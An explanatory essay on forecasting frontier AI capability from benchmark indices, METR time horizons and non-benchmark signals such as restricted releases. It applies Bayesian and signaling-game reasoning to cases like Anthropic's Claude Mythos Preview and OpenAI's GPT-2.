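# How forecasters should weigh non-benchmark evidence of frontier AI capability

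## Why are published benchmark scores not enough?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix or mathematical problems. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and independent organisations run tests of their own. Most forecasts of AI progress start by plotting these scores against release dates and extending the line. The method deserves its popularity because anyone can check the figures and rival companies' models are tested on the same questions.

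Non-benchmark evidence is any observation, other than a benchmark score, that bears on what a model can do. Examples include a government warning, a delayed launch, a jump in revenue, and a company's decision to give a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This evidence is patchy and easy to misread. Forecasters would have little use for it if benchmarks were complete and reliable, so its value depends on how far benchmarks fall short.

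### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark is informative only for a while. Early models fail nearly all of it, later ones pass nearly all of it, and two models are comparable only if both took it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by estimating one number per model from many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They suppose that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

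score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and solved for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit those scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do, but their estimates predict individual scores fairly well where data are plentiful.

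Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Among earlier models, the top score rose by 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has the highest score at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is as wide as more than five months of progress at the current rate. Three other models score within 1.5 points of Fable 5, so the index cannot reliably rank the four.

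### Difficulty in human hours

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to show how its success rate changes as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

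The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. They also don't have an even chance of success on every task at the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a task that takes a freelancer two hours may take someone who knows the code much less time.

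The current figures date from November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's looser figure of "about a work week", but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

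### Saturation and changed tests

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model four units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2%, and a model five units above it scores 99.3%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, so this gap of about one percentage point would represent almost two years of improvement, and a few faulty questions could obscure it. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, which is why Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are too high.

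Time horizons have the same weakness, because METR can locate the 50% success point only if the model fails some tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task set, Time Horizon 1.1, had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. For much of 2026, then, forecasters could not use the best-known measure of AI progress to distinguish a model that can do a day's work from one that can do a week's.

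The remedy is harder tasks, but changing the tasks also changes the scale of measurement. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the seven systems that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new scores against the old was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, four doublings on the old version become nearly five on the new one, so a 16-fold gain becomes a 28-fold gain for the same models. Seven systems is a very small sample, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would require about 31.

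The November 2026 update changed the tasks again. Projecting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours at the current pace, the best models of the autumn should have reached between 50 and 70 hours, but they reached 27. The headline figures don't explain the gap. The new tasks may be harder per hour of human time, or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high, which its interval easily allows.

Estimated rates of progress are more reliable than estimated capability levels, at least while the tasks stay the same. LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by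 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

### Late scores, missing scores and missing skills

The models a forecaster most wants to know about may have no score at all. A METR measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every important release. Its May 2026 list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the published method for the ECI, Ho and colleagues drop any model with results on three or fewer of their benchmarks, so a company that releases only two scores, however impressive, leaves its model without an ECI score. Epoch's September data contain no score for Mythos Preview, which was announced five months earlier.

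Giving outside reviewers access does not fully solve this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives conclusions about how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Published scores tend to measure work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress on three measures sped up after reasoning models arrived, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. METR's November update included some of these harder-to-verify tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue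 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

The commentator Ramez Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times what OpenAI reports from its internal work and 41 times what Google reports. These multiples are unreliable because they come from converting one index into another and then comparing tidy test tasks with messy office work. But the direction of the gap is consistent with Hong's result, and a forecaster who reads 27 hours as "can replace an employee for three days" is going well beyond what METR measured.

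### How thin is the record?

Costa's paper began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and turned into an audit of whether the public data could support one. Costa set a data cutoff of 12 August 2026 and selected 62 systems, of which 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight (anyone can download them). Costa also collected 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections, each with its source.

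Many forecasts tie capability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. To do this, a forecaster needs systems with both a compute estimate and a capability measurement. Of the 62 systems, 43 have compute estimates and 26 have METR horizons, but only seven have both. The gaps are systematic. Every open-weight system has a compute estimate, but none has a horizon. Companies stopped disclosing training compute at about the time their systems' capabilities became most interesting, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lack a compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026.

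The results also come from few sources. Of the 71 events that carry a substantive number, 52 (73%) are readings from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa squares each source's share and adds the squares, as economists do to measure market concentration, and gets 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the record is as concentrated as if it had 1.85 equally represented sources, although it has 16. The 52 readings use the same set of tasks and share any flaws in it, so they are not 52 independent confirmations.

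The audit covers only a sample of systems, and Costa lists four known systems that it omits. Costa also chose systems partly because they had the records that the original compute analysis needed, which probably inflates METR's share. Ho and colleagues' index draws on 38 benchmarks, which suggests that the wider record is much broader than 1.85 sources. The count of seven is harder to dismiss, because forecasters cannot obtain compute figures that companies don't disclose.

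### Why "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning

Even if the scores were complete and current, an index of capability would have no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues' equation fits the data equally well if one adds the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by the same factor and divides the slopes by that factor, so someone has to choose the scale. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, which gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. Epoch's published index uses another convention, and the two models score 126 and 150. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the first scale and 19% higher on the second, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on where the zero was put.

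Differences between scores are somewhat more useful, but they depend on the assumed curve. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope between the two tests was 0.98 on the logit scale, which corresponds to a logistic curve, 1.31 in plain percentages, and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale.

Human time tracks a task's difficulty for an AI unevenly, even though an hour is a real unit and zero hours is a real zero. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are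 tenfold increases.

Whether progress looks steady or explosive also depends on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues found that their capability index predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon quite closely (R² = 0.85), so linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A reader may find the first reassuring and the second alarming, though both reflect much the same data. A forecast is easier to defend if it names a threshold and specifies the scale and its version.

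### Level, rate and date

A forecaster may want to know a model's present level, the rate of progress, or the date of a future milestone. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others. As an illustration, a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours, or 22 months away at the present rate. If the true level today is lower by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the milestone arrives a little over four months later. If doublings take 20% longer than METR estimates, the delay is about the same. For more distant milestones, the delay from the error in the rate grows with every further doubling, while the delay from the error in the level stays the same.

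News of a strong model is mainly evidence about the level of capability. It may also point to a capability shift, meaning that the model's abilities are clearly above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. An impressive model that arrives on schedule only continues the trend. Epoch's trend line is at 159.6 for 9 April 2026, and the 90% interval for a new leading model extends to 164.2. A model released that day would have had to be about four months ahead of the trend to exceed that upper bound.

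| Kind of evidence | Present level | Rate of progress | Date of a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to selected partners only | Direct, if the stated reason is the real one | Little from a single case | Only by way of the level |
| Government previews, warnings and restrictions | Direct, if officials tested the model | Little | Only by way of the level |
| Release dates, delays and results from unreleased models | A minimum for what the company has | The spacing between models | How far public models lag behind internal ones |
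| Staff reports and insiders' statements | What internal models do day to day | How fast research is moving | Outright predictions |
| Revenue, spending and computing prices | What customers will pay for | Computing power on order | What companies are betting on |

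## How much should a single signal move a forecast?

A restricted release, in which a company gives a model only to selected organisations, is evidence about how capable the model is. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to judge how strong that evidence is, by estimating how likely a restricted release would be if a given hypothesis about the model's capability were true and how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false.

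### Bayes' rule in odds form

Call the hypothesis H and the signal E. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H once E has appeared, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same rule gives the probability that H is false:

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

The overall probability of the signal, P(E), appears in both lines, so dividing the first by the second removes it:

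P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The odds on a hypothesis H after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. To convert odds to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses the likelihood ratio to define what counts as news. A signal is neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth, which makes the ratio 1. A neutral signal should not change anyone's mind, however dramatic it looks.

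### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model is at least six months ahead of trend, which at the current rate means about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose the company would restrict the release 50% of the time if the model were that far ahead and 10% of the time if it were not. If the company does restrict it, the likelihood ratio is 5, the odds become 5 to 9, and the probability rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

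Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 imaginary launches, 100 involve a model that far ahead, and companies restrict 50 of them. Companies also restrict 90 of the other 900. So 50 of the 140 restricted releases, or about 36%, involve a model that far ahead.

Now suppose companies restrict 40% of the models that are not ahead, perhaps because they lack the computing power to serve everyone. Then 360 of the 900 launches are restricted, the ratio falls to 1.25, and the probability rises only to 12%. Companies with strong models behave as before, so the higher false-alarm rate alone makes the update negligible instead of substantial.

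| False-alarm rate | Ratio if strong models are restricted 50% of the time | Probability after the signal, from 10% | Highest possible probability, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 53% | 69% |
| 10% | 5 | 36% | 53% |
| 25% | 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 12% | 22% |

Even if companies restrict every model that is far ahead, as in the last column, a 40% false-alarm rate keeps the probability below one in four. Forecasters would usually learn more by asking how often companies would restrict an ordinary model than by focusing, as they tend to, on whether companies would restrict a very strong one.

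A forecaster who finds false-alarm rates of 10% and 40% equally plausible should use their average, 25%, which gives a forecast of 18%. Averaging the two resulting forecasts, 36% and 12%, would give 24%, which is too high because seeing a restricted release is evidence that such releases are common.

An ordinary public launch is also evidence. With the original figures, companies release 860 of the 1,000 models publicly, and 50 of those are far ahead, so a public launch lowers the probability that a model is far ahead from 10% to about 6%. Forecasters who raise their estimates after restricted releases but don't lower them after ordinary ones will gradually come to overestimate every model.

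A forecaster also has to justify the starting probability. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new leading model in April 2026 extended only about four months ahead of trend. A forecaster who accepted that interval would start below 5%, and a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise a 5% probability to 21%.

### What a signal costs the sender

There are too few launches to estimate these probabilities from records alone, so forecasters also have to reason about why companies act as they do. Economists have studied this problem since Spence asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer could learn about an applicant's ability from their education.

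In Spence's example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger applicants are worth 2. Education doesn't change their productivity. Getting y units of education costs a weaker applicant y and a stronger applicant y/2, because stronger applicants find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Weaker applicants won't get y* units if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. Stronger applicants will if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

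Education can separate the two groups only if it costs them different amounts. Spence describes an equilibrium in which everyone buys education because employers would otherwise assume they were less productive. Employers learn nothing from education in that case, so its likelihood ratio is 1 even if it is very expensive.

Restricting a model's release is weaker evidence of a company's sincerity than is popularly argued. The company gives up the most revenue when the model is strong and customers would have paid a lot for it, and very little when the model is unfinished or too expensive to run for the public. Spence's mechanism requires the opposite, because a signal is credible when it costs less for companies whose claims are true. Letting competent outsiders use the model is better evidence, because a company that had exaggerated would expect them to find out.

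Two of Spence's other assumptions fit AI companies badly. First, Spence considers senders who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas AI companies launch models every few months. A company with a reputation has more to lose from a false claim, but it also has a reason to cultivate an image of caution. Second, Spence's employer eventually discovers how productive each recruit is and corrects any mistaken beliefs. Outsiders may wait months for a measurement of a restricted model, so a misreading of the signal can go uncorrected for that long.

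### When talk is free

Most statements about a model cost the company almost nothing. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has had a similar effect on corporate disclosure, making an impressive account of a firm's technology about equally cheap to write whatever the firm can do. This removes the cost difference that Spence's sorting depends on.

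Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that cheap talk conveys nothing when every sender, strong or weak, wants the same response. If job applicants could just announce their ability, they would all claim whatever level earned the highest wage, and employers would ignore these claims. A company has the same problem if it wants investors to think as highly as possible of its model, whatever the model's quality.

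Talk can still be informative when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In the usual version, the sender wants the receiver to overestimate the quantity, but only by a limited amount. Such a sender can credibly report which of a few ranges contains the quantity, but not its exact value.

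Suppose capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the company wants the forecaster's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth, disliking misses of that target in either direction equally. At most two messages are then credible: "low", for anything below 0.3, and "high", for anything above it. The forecaster responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no company gains by sending the wrong message. If the company wants the estimate to be only 0.02 above the truth, up to five messages can be credible. If it wants 0.25 or more, its messages convey no information. When outsiders cannot check a claim, then, the forecaster should interpret it coarsely, for example by reading "eleven months ahead of our last model" as "well ahead", which may be credible even if the exact figure is not.

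The model assumes that the receiver knows which way the sender is biased, but an AI company's bias is often unclear. Investors and customers reward it for seeming powerful, regulators may reward it for seeming cautious, and it may not want to alarm its rivals. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes a case in which OpenAI understated a capability. The company had tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. By Chan's account, the improvements added up to a statistically significant effect. OpenAI instead treated each stage as a separate hypothesis, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. A forecaster who routinely assumed that companies overstate their capabilities would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

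Lying is also usually risky for a company, since exposed lies damage its reputation and can bring legal penalties. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies this case, which falls between cheap talk and claims that the sender cannot falsify. In an article on cheap talk, Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information through ordinary conversation rather than through the kind of costly signals Spence described.

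A company's comparison of its model's abilities can be more credible than a boast about one of them. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that someone may be able to rank several qualities honestly even when nobody would believe their claim about any single one. A company that wants to look good at everything gains less from misreporting the order than from exaggerating one ability. The claim that a model is "better at finding software flaws than at writing" may therefore deserve more weight than the claim that it is "extraordinary at finding software flaws".

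### When silence is news

If buyers can check a seller's claims, the seller can still withhold information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller who has apples therefore discloses how many.

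Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledges that this requires an extreme form of verification, because the buyer must in effect be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Sobel adds that the buyer and salesman must agree on what counts as better.

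Grossman's argument also requires claims that are easy to communicate and check. A doctor can easily show which medical school she attended, but not that she is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Many claims about AI models are more like the second claim. For such cases, Grossman proposes a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if something observable goes wrong, such as a car breaking down. An AI company could offer refunds when its model failed at named tasks, which would cost the company more if the model were weak.

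Published test results are easier to check, but gaps in them are still hard to interpret. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) examined the main results tables of four AI vendors. The vendors reported none of the 28 possible results on seven benchmarks that test how well a model finds and uses material in long texts. They reported 20 of 28 on seven coding and agent benchmarks. Some vendors may be hiding terrible results, but others may never have run the long-text tests, or may think their customers don't care. Grossman's reasoning would imply that all four are hiding terrible results, but it assumes the buyer knows that the seller has the information, as the apple buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples.

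Outsiders could fill such gaps if companies let them. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that companies publish many transparency documents while using contracts to limit outside evaluation. Cohere's terms of use, for example, restrict benchmarking. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and press reports linked the decision to benchmarking. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available before 2020, but developers have since become more selective about what they share.

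A company's silence can suggest that it is ahead rather than behind, because a company with a valuable lead may have the most reason to stay quiet. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, and the competitor may speed up. A faster competitor would hurt an advanced laboratory more, so in the model advanced laboratories publish their findings less often.

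In Ding's numerical illustration, 70% of laboratories with such a finding are advanced. Advanced laboratories publish the finding 18% of the time and the others 28%, so publication has a likelihood ratio of 0.64 and lowers the probability that a laboratory is advanced from 70% to 60%. A warning is still strong evidence of progress, because Ding's figures imply that only 22% of all laboratories are advanced, but it is weaker evidence than the same finding from a random inspection. Silence lowers the probability from 22% to about 20%, whereas in Grossman's example it proved that the box was empty.

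Ding chose these figures to illustrate a theory, and the result holds only if a rival could still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, so advanced laboratories would want to disclose it. Real warnings also often come with benchmark scores, which Ding's model leaves out. Still, the model shows why a forecaster should not treat an AI company's silence as a sign of weakness.

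With better disclosure rules, forecasters could again treat the lack of a published report as evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers agreements under which a developer could block publication of outside assessors' findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of their work. Readers would then know that findings existed and would have some reason to be suspicious if no report appeared.

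### Evidence that someone has selected

Someone has usually chosen which results to publish. The forecaster should therefore estimate the probability that the company would have such a result to publish, which may be much higher than the probability of getting that result in any one test.

Milgrom analyses a seller who has N observations but can show the buyer only k of them. The seller shows the k best. A sensible buyer accepts them as true and assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown.

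Suppose, for illustration, that an impressive result turns up in 50% of tests when a model is far ahead of trend and in 10% of tests when it is not. An impressive result on a single test named in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises a 10% prior to 36%. If the company instead runs 20 independent tests and publishes only the best result, a model that is ahead will almost certainly produce at least one impressive result, but a model that is not ahead will also do so with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14, and the published result raises the 10% prior only to 11%.

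The update is larger if the company publishes its three best results and all are impressive. A model that is not ahead gets three or more impressive results about 32% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.1 and a 26% probability that the model is ahead. These figures are only a guide because real tests of one model are not independent, but they show why a long list of good results is much stronger evidence than a single spectacular one.

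Forecasters seldom know how many tests a company ran. Milgrom suggested modelling N, the number of tests, as a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue the idea. A simple version averages over the possible values of N. If the company is equally likely to have run one test or 20, a single impressive result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and raises the probability to 15%. That is much closer to the probability for 20 tests than to the probability for one.

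*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations, and Chan gives examples. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on the MMLU exam, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step, and compared this with rivals' scores obtained without that prompt. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The announcement also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Anthropic had itself compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old scores for GPT-4, although a newer version of GPT-4 beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

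### Are launch documents just advertising?

Sceptics say that forecasters should read launch documents as advertisements. A leading model is expensive to build, and the company publishes these documents to attract customers and investors. Warnings of danger can serve the same purpose. Ding cites an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI competes with Anthropic and may have its own reasons for saying so.

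A biased source is still useful if its bias is known and steady, so how much the bias varies matters more than how large it is. If a company's claims about its lead have always been four months too generous, a claim of ten months means six. If the exaggeration has ranged from nothing to eight months, the same claim could mean anything from two months to ten, and the forecaster should stay closer to the prior.

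Correcting for a company's bias doesn't help when it makes the same claim at every launch, because the claim barely depends on the model. If companies call 90% of their ordinary new models a major advance, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.11, and it raises a 10% prior that a new model is a major advance to at most 11%.

The sceptics are therefore right about slogans, but discarding the rest of the document would be a mistake. Chan is scathing about headline claims but finds that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct. Forecasters should believe those specific claims, but discount them as evidence because companies choose which results to report. Admissions that hurt the company need a smaller discount, provided the forecaster has worked out which audience they hurt it with, since an admission that a model is dangerous may put off customers and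 impress investors.

### Questions to ask of any signal

- Who observed what? An engineer who used the model for a week has different evidence from an official who read the company's summary. A derived report, which repeats another source's information and adds no observation of its own, should not move the forecast again.

- What did the signal cost to send, and would it have cost more if the claim were false? Giving up sales fails this test if the model was not ready to sell. Letting a sceptical expert try the model usually passes it.

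- What else would have produced it? A company might restrict a model because it is short of computing power, has unfinished safety tests, faces legal uncertainty or wants publicity. If each of these unrelated reasons had a one-in-ten chance of holding back an ordinary model, at least one of them would do so 34% of the time. False-alarm rates are easy to underestimate because people tend to consider one innocent explanation at a time.

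- How often has it appeared without a capability shift? Suppose that none of the last five models that stayed on trend had a restricted release. The false-alarm rate is still not zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case with the signal and one without, which gives 1/7, or 14%. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed 7, and a 10% prior cannot rise above 44%.

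## What does giving a model only to selected partners show?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Eleven partners received it for defensive work. Seven were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

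Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). The company had no plans to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

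To support its claims, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

The roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October it moved the existing members into a wider verification programme, in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access.

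### Why would a company hold a model back?

Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release. The company could also have been short of computing power, found the model too expensive to run for the public, or wanted the publicity. These explanations can all be true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Who gets the model | What ends the restriction | What outsiders find |
|---|---|---|---|
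| Real danger | Vetted defenders | Working safeguards | An unusually strong dangerous skill |
| Scarce computing power | The most valuable customers | More capacity | Nothing in particular |
| High running cost | Anyone willing to pay | Cheaper running | A good but expensive model |
| Publicity | Famous names | A well-timed public launch | Less than the announcement promised |

Running cost is the easiest explanation to test, because the price has since fallen by 68%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest model in the series at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic still supplies it only to vetted organisations. But the public can buy Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Restricting access to Mythos 5.2 therefore would not save Anthropic money or computing power.

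That is good evidence about today's restriction but weaker evidence about April, when Anthropic may have lacked both the safeguards and the computing capacity for a public launch. The first Fable model came out in June, and a shortage of computing power could have eased in those two months.

Publicity is harder to separate from danger, because a dangerous model also makes headlines. Anthropic was already getting attention before the launch. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) recalls that Fortune reported in March that the company was testing Claude Mythos, and that shares in cybersecurity firms fell. The software developer Willison (2026) agreed with Anthropic on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A launch-day reaction can show that a knowledgeable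 outsider found the claim of danger plausible, but only tests of the model could show whether it was true.

The $100 million in credits isn't a costly signal of the kind Spence described, because the offer would have cost Anthropic less if the model had been poor and partners had left most of the credits unspent. Valuing the credits at list price also overstates what the usage costs the company to supply. The donations cost the same whatever the model could do.

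Two other features of the launch are more persuasive. Anthropic gave the model to Google, a direct competitor, and to security companies whose staff could judge it. It also published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of many flaws that were still unrepaired. A hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about a document but no longer matches if anyone alters the text. Once maintainers repair a flaw, Anthropic can release the description, and anyone can check it against the hash. A company that had made up its findings would have to expect exposure within months.

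### The precedent of GPT-2

Seven years earlier, OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

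MIT Technology Review reported that the smaller version was 8% of the size of the full one. In May OpenAI adopted what it called "staged release", publishing a 345-million-parameter model and sharing the two largest versions with selected partners. It released the full model nine months after the first announcement, when it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm, as people often say, depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that GPT-2 was ahead of earlier models, the restriction was a roughly accurate signal. OpenAI's results table shows GPT-2 setting new records on ten measures, but it includes only tests on which the model set one. On question answering and summarisation, GPT-2 was far behind specialised systems.

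On the question of whether GPT-2 was dangerous, the case looks more like a false alarm, but the evidence is poor. The public had only the smaller versions during the nine quiet months, so the restriction itself may have prevented some misuse. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

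How a forecaster classifies GPT-2, a single model from 2019, can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster has records of 20 models that were not ahead of trend, including GPT-2, and that GPT-2 is the only one its developer withheld. Laplace's rule gives a false-alarm rate of 2/22, or 9%. If the forecaster instead counts GPT-2 as ahead of trend, 19 ordinary models remain, none of them withheld, and the rate is 1/21, or 5%. If companies restrict half of the models that are ahead, the likelihood ratio is 5.5 in the first case and 10.5 in the second. Seeing a model restricted would then raise a 10% prior that it is ahead of trend to 38% or 54%, respectively.

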